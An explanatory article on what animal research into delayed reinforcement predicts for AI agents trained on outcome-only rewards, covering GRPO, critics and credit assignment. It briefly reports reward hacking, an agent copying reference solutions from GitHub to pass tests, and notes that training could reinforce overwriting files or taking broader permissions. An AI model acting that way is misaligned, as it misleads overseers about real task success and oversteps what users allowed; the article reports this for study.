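# What research on delayed reinforcement in animals predicts about AI agents trained only on outcomes

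## Reinforcement in the animal laboratory and in AI training

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its consequences. Psychologists have studied it in animals since the 1890s, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike timed cats as they learned to escape from latched boxes to reach food. Computer scientists later borrowed the word for reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a program according to a numerical score. AI companies now use these methods to turn language models into agents, which work on a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and searching the web. In the simplest version, outcome-only training, each attempt at a task gets a single score based only on the final result. Animal psychologists have spent a century studying similar arrangements, including rewards that come late, rewards that follow a behaviour by coincidence,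 and signals that stand in for a reward.

Suppose a coding agent works for 200 steps to fix a bug in an unfamiliar program. Somewhere in the middle, it finds and repairs the faulty function. It also rereads files, reruns tests that already pass, and, just before it stops, writes a summary file that nobody requested. Hidden tests then run on the program. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of what else the agent did.

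### The laboratory vocabulary

An *operant behaviour* is one whose frequency depends on what follows it. The standard example is a rat pressing a lever in a small chamber, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed in the 1930s. A *reinforcer* is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, such as a food pellet for a hungry rat. Whether something is a reinforcer depends only on this effect, so if a rat has just eaten its fill and pellets no longer change how often it presses, they are not reinforcers for it at that moment.

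*Delay* is the time between the behaviour and the reinforcer. If the feeder releases its pellet ten seconds after the press, the rat will spend those seconds sniffing, grooming or turning round, so some other behaviour will be closer in time to the food than the press was. The effect of a reward shrinks as the delay grows, along a curve psychologists call the delay gradient.

*Contiguity* is closeness in time, whatever caused the reward. If a timer happens to drop a pellet just after the rat scratches its ear, scratching and food are contiguous, although the scratching did nothing to bring the food. *Contingency* is the difference that the behaviour makes to the chance of reward:

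$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no behaviour})$$

If food arrives in 80% of the minutes in which the rat presses the lever and in 10% of the minutes in which it does not, the contingency between pressing and food is the difference, 0.7. When a timer delivers the food, it comes equally often whether or not the rat scratches, so the contingency between scratching and food is zero. Skinner called behaviour "superstitious" when accidental pairings with food keep it going.

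In the coding example, contiguity and contingency conflict. The repair made the tests pass, but it came perhaps a hundred steps before the reward. The summary file came a step or two before the reward and had no effect on the tests.

Reinforcement strengthens a behaviour in a particular setting. If pellets follow presses only while a light is on, a rat learns to press when the light is on and to stop when it goes out. This carries over to language models, where the setting is all the text in the model's context: the instructions, its own earlier steps and the results those steps returned.

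### How outcome-only training works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. An agent's step, such as a command that opens a file, is also a run of tokens. Surrounding software, called the harness, executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*. Strengthening a behaviour therefore means, fairly exactly, making its tokens more probable in similar contexts than they were before training.

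A widely used method for training on outcomes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, which differ because it draws its tokens at random, and a grader scores each one. If two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean score is 0.25. The training program subtracts this mean from each score, which leaves 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It then divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, a measure of their spread (here 0.433), to get about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. Finally, the program adjusts the model to raise the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lower the probability of every token in the failing ones, in proportion to each attempt's adjusted score.

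That number is the *advantage*. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ in attempt } i.$$

The equation subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the attempt. The letter $t$, which marks a token's position, appears only on the left side. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states in a formal remark that a token's advantage equals that of the whole response, regardless of the token's position. The tokens of the repair and those of the summary file therefore all get the same +1.73.

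With pass-fail scores, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of attempts that passed. A pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight:

| Attempts that passed | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When only one of eight attempts at a task passes, training reinforces every token in that attempt seven times as strongly as the tokens in a passing attempt at a task where seven of eight pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the task contributes nothing to learning.

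*DeepSeekMath* uses two methods to keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from moving any one token's probability away from its old value, and a penalty grows as the model departs from a reference copy of itself. Neither method depends on the token's role in the response.

Developers vary this method, and one point of disagreement is whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing biases training towards tasks on which nearly all attempts come out alike, but not dividing reduces the contribution of tasks on which only a few attempts succeed, and the model may have most to learn from those. The coding-software company Cursor doesn't divide. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every attempt in a group is equally correct, division magnifies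 small differences in behaviour. Such attempts can still get different scores because Cursor also scores things like length and style. For example, if four of eight correct attempts score 1.00 and the other four score 0.99 because they ran slightly longer, the formula with division gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four had solved the task and four had failed.

### How long the tasks are

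In *DeepSeekMath*, the attempts were answers to mathematics questions, at most 1,024 tokens long, and a second model scored them. Agents' attempts, or trajectories, are much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. A turn is one response from the model plus whatever its tools return. One reported software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

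A 200-step attempt is long by today's standards, but some training runs go well past that. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how Cursor trains on coding tasks that take hundreds of actions and produce more text than the model can hold at once. The model stops at intervals to summarise its work and continues from the summary, and the final reward applies to every token it wrote, including the summaries. In one test, an early version worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. The Decoder reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI built its model GLM-5.2 for coding jobs of several hours and thousands of steps. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the same model, the training tasks ran so long that the developers cut attempts into pieces. This made averaging over a group awkward, so they replaced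 GRPO with an older method in which a second network, the critic, judges each attempt individually.

Researchers who train such agents regard the single late score as a problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, lists sparse rewards and coarse credit assignment among the difficulties of long tasks. Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to the result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that in both training and evaluation, a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by building signals for the individual steps.

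Pure outcome-only training is therefore somewhat idealised. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher*, an agent for online research, comes fairly close, since its developers trained it on outcome rewards. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for clumsy tool use. For the later Composer 2.5, it also inserted written hints during training when the model made a wrong tool call, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The pure case should still be understood first, because in it only the final score could separate the useful steps from the rest.

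### Useful, wrongly rewarded and incidental behaviour

A successful trajectory contains different kinds of behaviour, and conflating them causes much confusion. Some of it is *useful*, meaning that it raises the chance of reward by doing the task. Reading the error message and repairing the faulty function it led to are both useful in this sense.

Behaviour that raises the chance of reward because of a flaw in the reward is usually called reward hacking. For example, a pass-fail check on code cannot distinguish a solution that the agent worked out from one that it copied, and an agent with internet access can fetch the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 took shortcuts of this sort during training more often than its predecessor had. The developers added a filter that flagged suspicious tool calls, had another language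 model judge them, and fed the agent dummy data when a call was a shortcut. To the learner, copying resembles useful behaviour because the contingency between copying and reward is real and positive, but the reward does not match what the developers wanted.

*Incidental behaviour* appears in rewarded attempts without making success more likely. A clear example is the summary file, whose contingency with the reward is zero, or slightly negative if writing it takes time the agent needed.

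In principle, an experiment can show whether a given act contributes to success. The experimenter restores the agent and its files to their exact state just before the act, lets the agent continue many times with the act and many times with an alternative, and compares the pass rates. Zhang sets out the conditions under which this comparison is unbiased, mainly that the restored state matches the original, including the parts that the transcript does not show. Comparing finished attempts with and without a summary file gives much weaker evidence, because agents may tend to write the file when they believe they are done, in which case it would accompany success without contributing to it.

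The sorting also has to be done for each act in its context, not for whole types of act. Rerunning a test is useful right after a change to the code it covers, but running it a third time with nothing changed is not. Rereading a file makes sense if the model can no longer see the earlier reading. Even a summary can be useful, as it is for Cursor's agent, which has to continue from it. In the running example the agent still has all its text in view, so the rereading is idle, but an observer who only counted rereadings could not know that.

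A century of research on animals may not help predict which incidental behaviours outcome-only training should strengthen. A food pellet most strengthens whatever the animal did just before receiving it, but the GRPO formula gives no extra weight to actions close to the reward. GRPO also compares each attempt with seven others and lowers the probability of the summary file in every failed attempt that includes one. A rat in a chamber has no such comparison group. On the other hand, the formula credits everything in a successful attempt, which seems likely to encourage accidental habits.

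The answer affects what deployed agents are like to work with and how far people can trust them unattended. Hidden tests cover a small part of what an agent does. The rest depends on the habits it had before training and any that training added. Cursor's team watched for new habits as Composer 2 trained and found that the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to do everything through the terminal and ignore its other tools. The team sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. A stray summary file wastes a few seconds of a user's time, but the same process would also act on riskier habits, such as overwriting files without a backup or taking broader permissions than the job requires, provided the tests still pass.

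The remedy also depends on the kind of behaviour. Developers can stop an agent from copying solutions by fixing the check that rewards copying. A stricter test of the code would not stop the agent from writing the summary file, because the file never affected the test result.

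## How delay changes what animals learn

Early experiments on delayed reward contradicted each other. The psychologist John B. Watson found that animals learned to dig through sawdust for food just as easily when they had to wait thirty seconds to eat as when they ate at once. Warden and Haas found that even a five-minute wait did not slow learning in a maze. Hamilton and Wolfe, in separate maze experiments, found much poorer learning with a one-minute wait. Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, traced the difference to where the animals waited. In the first two experiments, the animals went straight into the feeding compartment, where a perforated lid kept them from the food. Hamilton and Wolfe kept their animals outside the compartment during the wait. Because the compartment and the covered food had preceded so many meals, reaching them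 was itself an immediate reward. Psychologists call a signal that becomes rewarding in this way a conditioned reinforcer.

### Ways of arranging a delay

A delay is *signalled* if the animal's response causes a change, such as a light coming on, that lasts until the food arrives. It is *unsignalled* if the chamber looks and sounds the same throughout. The effects of the late food and the immediate signal are hard to separate when a delay is signalled, because a rat that keeps pressing may be working for the light.

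A signal during the delay can make a large difference. In Khaydarov and Lattal (2026), *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement*, pairs of pigeons earned grain by pecking their keys within half a second of each other, and the wait for the grain grew by 0.10 or 0.25 seconds after each delivery. Coordination generally held up better when a signal accompanied the wait, staying closer to its level under immediate reward. Longer waits also make food rarer, which could itself reduce coordination. To control for this, on alternate days each pair received food at the same intervals as the day before, but immediately after a coordinated peck. Coordination was generally lower with the delay, so the rarity of food could not explain the whole decline.

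Even without a signal, what the animal does while it waits can affect the results. In a *nonresetting* delay, further presses don't affect the clock. If a rat presses again eight seconds into a ten-second delay, its pellet arrives only two seconds after that press. In a *resetting* delay, every press during the wait restarts the clock. This guarantees ten seconds between the last press and the food, but it also rewards pausing, because a rat that presses every nine seconds never eats. A low rate of pressing under a resetting delay may therefore mean that the rat has learned to wait.

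With a *stacked* delay, each press starts a separate delay and produces its own pellet, but the pellet from one press can arrive just after a later press.

### Learning without a signal

In 1948, the psychologist G. Robert Grice tried to remove every cue that could connect a rat's choice to a delayed reward. His rats chose between a black and a white alley, whose positions varied, and got food zero to ten seconds after a correct choice. They waited in the same surroundings whichever alley they had chosen. Even a half-second delay slowed learning, and with a ten-second delay most of the rats had still not learned after more than a thousand trials. Psychologists long took results like this as proof that learning requires an immediate reward, either real or conditioned (Barnes, 1978, *Place of Delay and Interference in Long Delay Learning*).

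But Grice's task was hard because the rat had to work out which feature of its choice mattered. Perin's rats had a simpler response to learn and did better. Perin trained 25 rats at each of four delays (0, 2, 5 and 10 seconds) and 16 at 30 seconds, and timed how quickly they responded. The rats with a two-second delay improved more slowly than those fed immediately, though their learning curve had much the same shape, and they were still slower to respond after 50 trials.

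Lattal and Gleeson (1990) went further by using rats and pigeons that had never been rewarded immediately for the response. The animals had learned to eat from the feeder but had not been taught to press or peck. They still acquired the response with unsignalled delays, which ranged from 5 to 30 seconds across experiments. Williams (1996) describes the controls in *Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum*. A resetting clock ensured that food never closely followed a response by accident. When the animals had the lever or key but got no food, they hardly responded, so time in the chamber was not enough to produce the behaviour.

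The click of the switch under the lever could still have served as a signal. Critchfield and Lattal (1993) removed it by having rats break a light beam near the back wall, which made no sound, and the rats still learned to do it. So an immediate consequence helps, but animals can learn without one.

Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave rats two levers for 14 sessions. One lever produced a pellet per press after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the other did nothing. All the groups came to favour the working lever, but those with longer delays learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower rate of pressing. Intact rats with the ten-second delay also pressed the useless lever somewhat more than intact rats with immediate food, although the twenty-second group did not clearly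 do so. Other rats had damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. They learned at least as well as intact rats when food was immediate but worse when it was delayed, which suggests that a rat's brain has some machinery specifically for linking actions to delayed rewards.

Escobar and Bruner (2007) gave rats seven levers, only one of which produced reinforcement, after delays of up to 32 seconds. The rats could still learn to press, but longer delays weakened their pressing, and they made some of their presses on levers that produced nothing. An experiment with only the working lever would not have detected presses on the other levers.

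Animals can therefore learn to repeat a response they already make occasionally, even if the reward comes half a minute later. But delay can prevent a trainer from shaping a new response. To shape a pigeon's key peck, a trainer rewards a turn towards the key, then a step closer, then a movement of the head, and so on until the bird pecks. An attempt to do this with a ten-second delay failed over more than ten sessions, because the bird had usually moved on from the movement the trainer had chosen by the time the food arrived. Lattal and Gleeson's animals didn't need shaping, because the equipment registered only complete presses or pecks. Delay seems to impair learning more when the reward has to select among small variations of a movement than when it only has to make an existing act more common.

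### The shape of the delay gradient

Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, measured the delay gradient directly. Thirsty rats faced a wall with 20 holes, and a poke into one of them brought water if enough time had passed since the last drink. A computer recorded every poke. For each one, the researchers noted how long before the water it came and whether the rat poked the same hole again at any time before the next drink. An exponential curve described the result:

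$$\text{Influence}(t) = c\,e^{-\lambda t} + b$$

Here $t$ is the time in seconds from the poke to the water, $b$ is the baseline chance that the rat repeats a poke regardless of the delay, and $c$ is the extra chance of repetition for a poke right before the water. The rate of decay, $\lambda$, was 0.38 per second when the researchers pooled the data from their ordinary laboratory rats. At that rate, a poke five seconds before the water gets about 15% ($e^{-0.38 \times 5} \approx 0.15$) of the extra strengthening of a poke right before it. Fitting a curve to each rat separately gave an average $\lambda$ of 0.95, at which the same drop takes only two seconds, so the exact figure is unreliable.

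Both versions are far too steep to explain rats that learn with a thirty-second delay. Johansen and colleagues attribute their short gradient partly to the many competing responses available and the rapid delivery of the water. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD*, a review of related work, gives a reason why competition should matter. Only one or a few events just before a reward could have caused it, but the number of candidates grows quickly further back in time. If an animal can do three different things each second, there are three possible one-second histories, nine two-second histories and 243 five-second histories. If a learner divided a fixed amount of credit among all histories of a given length, each history's share would shrink exponentially with that length.

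Experiments on choice usually produce a different curve, the hyperbola:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

In the hyperbolic model of discounting, $V = A/(1 + kD)$, where $V$ is the present value of a reward, $A$ its immediate value, $D$ the delay and $k$ the discount rate. One experiment with sugar solutions, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, found an average rate of 0.08 per second. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away is worth $1/(1 + 0.08 \times 10)$, or about 56% of an immediate one. *Rats' choices between one and two delayed reinforcers* (Mazur, 2007) found that a hyperbola predicted rats' choices well and an exponential did not. Its results also suggested that rats discount several times more slowly than pigeons.

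The experiments behind these formulas tested different things, so the formulas are not rivals. Mazur's rats chose between future rewards whose delays they already knew. Johansen and colleagues studied credit assignment, or which past acts a reward had strengthened. A rat could value a pellet enough to wait ten seconds for it and still be poor at learning which of its acts had produced it.

### Very short and very long delays

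A delay of about half a second can increase responding, although the gradient suggests that any delay should reduce it. Pigeons often peck in quick bursts. Suppose food becomes available at unpredictable times and the next peck collects it. If the food comes immediately, that peck will often follow a pause, because a pause leaves more time for food to become available than a burst does. With an unsignalled, nonresetting delay of half a second, the bird can fit in another peck or two before the food arrives, so the food follows a rapid run of pecks. The reward strengthens these rapid runs, even though the experimenter never required them, and the overall rate of pecking goes up as they become more common.

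A long delay makes an earned reward hard to distinguish from one that comes regardless of behaviour. Suppose a rat presses a lever about twice a minute at irregular times and gets a pellet thirty seconds after each press. When a pellet drops, the rat is no more likely to have pressed in the last few seconds than at any other time. Over those few seconds, the contingency between pressing and food is therefore close to zero, even though every pellet depended on a press. The rat could detect the connection only by comparing what happens thirty seconds after a press with what happens thirty seconds after doing something else.

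Food can provoke activity, including lever presses, so experimenters may find it hard to tell how much of a weak response to delayed food was learned. Williams argues for adding a second lever that produces nothing, because presses on it give an estimate of how much pressing the food provokes on its own.

### What happens during the wait

If delay harms learning because of competing events, animals should learn over much longer delays when there are few such events. In the 1970s Bow Tong Lett tested this with rats in a T-shaped maze. As soon as a rat had chosen left or right, she moved it to its home cage. After the delay she returned it to the start of the maze and fed it there if its choice had been correct. Her rats learned with delays of one to eight minutes and, in a later study, with a delay of an hour.

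Lett also kept the delay at two minutes and left some rats in the alley they had chosen for the first 15 or 60 seconds. The longer they stayed there, the worse they performed. Barnes kept the delay at one minute and varied where the rats waited. Those that waited in their home cages learned, those in the start box did not, and those in a separate box resembling the start box had intermediate results.

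Sam Revusky's theory of concurrent interference explains this pattern. The animal can connect the reward with its choice or with anything that happened in between, and each connection weakens the others. Events in the home cage interfere little because animals readily connect only events that belong to the same situation. Similarly, rats that drink flavoured water and fall ill hours later learn to avoid the flavour, because they don't readily connect illness with the sights and sounds of the intervening hours. Lett's result is a serious problem for any account in which only the length of the delay matters. At either decay rate from the nose-poking experiment, a choice made a minute before the food would get almost no credit.

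Kennon Lattal, who ran many of the experiments on unsignalled delay, drew a related conclusion in a 2010 review, *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior*. In his view, a delay weakens the reward's effect on the response and also redirects behaviour, because the animal always does something while it waits and the reward may reinforce that too. A rat that presses a lever, turns round and then sniffs the feeder may end up turning and sniffing more. Such behaviour may also help the animal time the wait, in which case psychologists call it collateral behaviour.

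William Baum, another behavioural psychologist, replies that delay impairs learning because it weakens the correlation between response and reward, not because closeness in time matters in itself. In his account, food provokes the activities that have gone along with it in the animal's experience, rather than strengthening whatever came before it. If a session is divided into ten-second slices and food comes immediately, the slices with presses are also the slices with pellets. With a thirty-second delay, a press and its pellet fall in different slices. Over slices of several minutes, presses and pellets would still rise and fall together, which could explain why animals can learn despite the delay, but only slowly.

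The experiments do not fully settle the matter. Resetting delays count against a simple version of the contiguity view, because animals learned to press even though no press came right before food. On the correlation view, rats should do better with a stacked delay, in which every press earns a pellet, than with a nonresetting delay, in which many presses earn nothing. But Williams reports that when Wilkenfield and colleagues (1992) compared the two, rats learned at comparable speeds and pressed at comparable rates. Both procedures let some presses fall close to food. The resetting delay does not, and some rats learned more slowly with it, though the reward for pausing may explain part of that. Closeness in time evidently helps animals learn, although they can learn without it.

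The two views lead to different predictions about incidental behaviour. If Lattal is right, an act that doesn't help produce the reward can still gain strength because it came just before the reward. On Baum's view, the act gains strength only if it accompanies reward more reliably than other acts do.

### The interval between rewards

All these accounts leave out how long the animal has gone without a reward. Vijay Mohan K. Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, tested the effect of this interval in Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and got a drop of sugar water about a second later. The next tone came after one minute for some mice and after ten minutes for others. The first group took an average of 94 pairings to begin licking when they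 heard the tone, and the second took 8.8. Because the second group's pairings were ten times further apart, both groups needed about the same total time.

When rewards were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the amount the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the interval between rewards. With an hour between pairings, they learned in 3.6 pairings, which was still faster than at shorter intervals but slower than the 1.3 this rule predicted. Mice that got only six pairings a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per pairing as those that got fifty, so having fewer pairings a day doesn't explain the faster learning at long intervals. When the researchers kept the tones a minute apart but omitted half the rewards, the mice that learned needed 45 rewards, about half as many as when every tone was rewarded. The learning rate therefore depended on the time between rewards rather than between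 tones.

Burke and colleagues explain this with a model that learns backwards from the reward. It estimates how often the tone came before sugar, $p(c \mid r)$, and converts that into how often sugar follows the tone:

$$p(r \mid c) = p(c \mid r)\,\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

The fraction compares how common sugar and tones are overall. The conversion is valid only if the fraction and $p(c \mid r)$ cover the same stretch of the past. The model updates the fraction continuously, but it can update $p(c \mid r)$ only when sugar arrives. If sugar comes a tenth as often, each arrival must therefore shift the estimate ten times as far. The researchers also tested a version of temporal-difference learning, a standard model in computer science and neuroscience in which the learner corrects its predictions from moment to moment. None of the settings they tried reproduced the proportional rule.

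Under the simple delay gradient, a reward has a fixed strength, and its effect on an earlier event is weaker the longer ago that event happened. In these experiments the time from tone to sugar stayed the same while the effect of each reward changed tenfold, so a curve measured at one spacing of rewards cannot predict how much an animal will learn per reward at another. Delay still matters, since *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* reports less responding to cues that preceded reward by 40 seconds than to cues that preceded it by 10. The proportional rule may not apply to lever pressing, because the mice learned what a tone predicted, not what their own actions produced.

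### What the gradient would predict for an agent

From the basic gradient alone, one would probably expect training to strengthen an AI agent's last steps before the reward most. If one crudely substitutes steps for seconds in the coding example, the hyperbola with $k = 0.08$ gives the repair, a hundred steps from the end, 11% of the full effect and the summary file, two steps from the end, 86%. The exponential with $\lambda = 0.38$ gives the repair less than a trillionth of one per cent and the summary file 47%. On either curve, the agent should pick up habits from the ends of its successful attempts, such as writing summaries and running one more check, much faster than it learns to find the faulty function.

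## How outcome-only training spreads credit over a long task

The delay gradient makes the wrong prediction for an agent trained with basic GRPO, which gives step 3 and step 200 of an attempt the same advantage. That advantage is also the same whether the tests take a second or an hour to run.

Equal advantages do not move all tokens equally, though. If the model was already 99% sure of a token, training can hardly make it more probable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, estimate how strongly an update pushes on the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens. The square of this strength is

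$$1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and the sum runs over all the tokens it could have written. With two possible tokens, one that had a probability of 0.5 gets a push fifty times as strong as one that had a probability of 0.99. Many tokens in an agent's attempt leave the model little choice, such as the end of a long file name. Training therefore acts mainly on the points where the agent could easily have done something else, and those can come anywhere in the attempt.

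The update also adds up the pushes from all the attempts in a group, which partly cancel where the attempts coincide. Suppose eight attempts begin by reading the error message, in the same words. Four then open file A, and three of those pass; the other four open file B, and one passes. Each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the pushes on reading the error message sum to zero, those on opening file A to +2 and those on opening file B to −2. The model learns something about which file to open, even though no single attempt showed that the choice mattered. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues cite work showing that comparison within a group can do some of the work of step-by-step rewards in this way. But attempts at a long task soon diverge. By step 100, each of the eight is probably in a situation that none of the others reached, and each action taken there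 gets the advantage of the whole attempt.

### Where a delay gradient returns

Some other training methods give less credit to actions further from the reward. The simplest way is discounting, which multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every step between an action and the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action 500 steps before the reward gets $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of the full credit. Language model training often treats each token as a step, in which case 500 steps may be a single long response.

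In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues used discounting when they trained simulated robots to walk. They equate their problem with what the psychologist Clark Hull called the distal reward problem in 1943. They use the discount to reduce noise. An action's distant effects are mixed up with the effects of everything else the robot does, so learning is steadier if the program ignores them. With a discount factor of 0.99, it roughly ignores whatever happens more than $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ steps later. Discounting also introduces bias, which they consider worse than noise because it doesn't average out with more data. A heavily discounted agent would keep undervaluing its early steps however many attempts it made.

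Their own method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds a critic network, which predicts the final reward from each point in the attempt. If $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that step (zero until the end in outcome-only training), then the surprise at that step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all the later ones:

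$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count towards an earlier step.

Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$, and the critic predicts a 30% chance of passing before the agent repairs the faulty function and 70% after it. The repair gets +0.4 credit immediately, a hundred steps before the tests run. Writing the summary file leaves the prediction at 70%, so it gets no direct credit. When the tests pass, the prediction rises from 0.7 to 1, and credit for this error of 0.3 is spread over earlier steps. Writing the summary file, two steps from the end, gets 0.27 and the repair gets 0.002. An accurate critic thus credits an action for its effect, however early it came, but credit for anything the critic did not predict goes mostly to the last few steps. If 70% was the right prediction, three in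 ten attempts fail, and in those writing the summary file gets −0.63, so its average credit over many attempts is zero.

The table compares the weight of the final result at three points in the 200-step attempt. The first row uses the hyperbola for animals' choices, with steps in place of seconds.

| Rule | Step 3 | Repair (100 steps before the reward) | Summary file (2 steps before) |
|---|---|---|---|
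| Hyperbola, $k = 0.08$ | 6% | 11% | 86% |
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 14% | 37% | 98% |
| GAE, $\lambda = 0.95$ (final surprise only) | 0.004% | 0.6% | 90% |
| GRPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With GAE, credit for early steps depends almost entirely on the critic, and critics are least reliable there. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested critics' reliability on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and ran each one forward several times. Then they checked how often the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results of those runs. Its accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task and was close to chance in the most distant third of cases. Distance from the reward therefore matters again, but it mainly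 makes the credit for early steps unreliable and doesn't give a useless late step a lasting advantage.

Developers can also flatten the gradient, so that credit falls off less steeply toward the early steps. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents and, following earlier work, raised $\lambda$ with the length of the attempt. Even at the first step, the real result then kept at least about 14% of the weight in one version and 51% in another.

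Time can also matter when an attempt is cut short. These command-line agents averaged 26 to 30 turns and could take at most 64. If an agent runs out of turns before it finishes, the tests will usually fail, and training then lowers the probability of everything in the attempt, including the good early steps. This penalises wasted turns wherever they occur. Credit would fall off much more steeply with distance from the outcome if developers cut long attempts into pieces and trained only on the last piece, because a repair made in an earlier piece would get no credit. Cursor avoids this by applying the final reward to every piece.

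### Length normalisation

The original GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Training therefore pushes each token in a 20,000-token attempt five times as hard as each token in a 100,000-token attempt with the same advantage, up if the attempts passed and down if they failed.

According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), GRPO's division by answer length favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. In its experiment with a small model on mathematics questions, answers kept getting longer under standard GRPO even after gains in reward had slowed. Removing the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of rewards stopped this runaway growth and made wrong answers much shorter. With division by length, when an agent fails a task, idle steps such as rereading files reduce the penalty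 on each of its other steps.

Most training software now weights every token in a group equally, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026). A long attempt then has more total influence because it contains more tokens. Under either rule, the early and late tokens of one attempt have equal weight.

### Noise grows with length

The result of an attempt depends on all 200 of its steps, so the other 199 obscure the effect of any one. The update is a sum with one term for each token, all multiplied by the same late result, and the variance of such a sum grows with the number of terms. Li and colleagues compare this build-up of noise to a random walk. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, part of the variance grows roughly linearly with length.

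Wei and colleagues measured how noise grows with task length in two simulated control tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a running robot. Their noise scale is the variance of the update from a single attempt, divided by the squared size of the average update. It is roughly the number of attempts needed in one update for the signal to be as large as the noise. When they lengthened the tasks 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 41-fold for the pendulum, from 13 to 533, and 28-fold for the robot, from 144 to 4,032.

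Language-model agents may not follow the same line. In a survey, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task, but also warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. Wei and colleagues' results with command-line agents fit the idea that GRPO's main problem is noise. GRPO scored up to 5.9 percentage points below methods with a critic when each update used 128 or 512 attempts, but the difference disappeared at 2,048. However, they did only one training run per setting.

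*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives another reason for the noise. A group's average reward reflects the chance of success at the start of the task, so it becomes a poor baseline in long interactions. By step 100, the agent may have found the bug in one attempt and be searching the wrong half of the program in another, but GRPO compares both attempts with the same average. A pointless step in the first attempt then gets credit because the agent was already in a good position.

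How many attempts it takes to see through the noise depends on how much a decision matters. Suppose that an agent begins half of its attempts by searching the program for the text of the error message, and that this lifts its chance of success from 50% to 51%. After $N$ attempts, half with the search and half without, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{N/2} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{N/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

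Detecting the difference of 0.01 at two standard errors takes 40,000 attempts, because $2/\sqrt{N}$ must be no more than 0.01. A decision that makes a difference of ten percentage points requires only 400 attempts.

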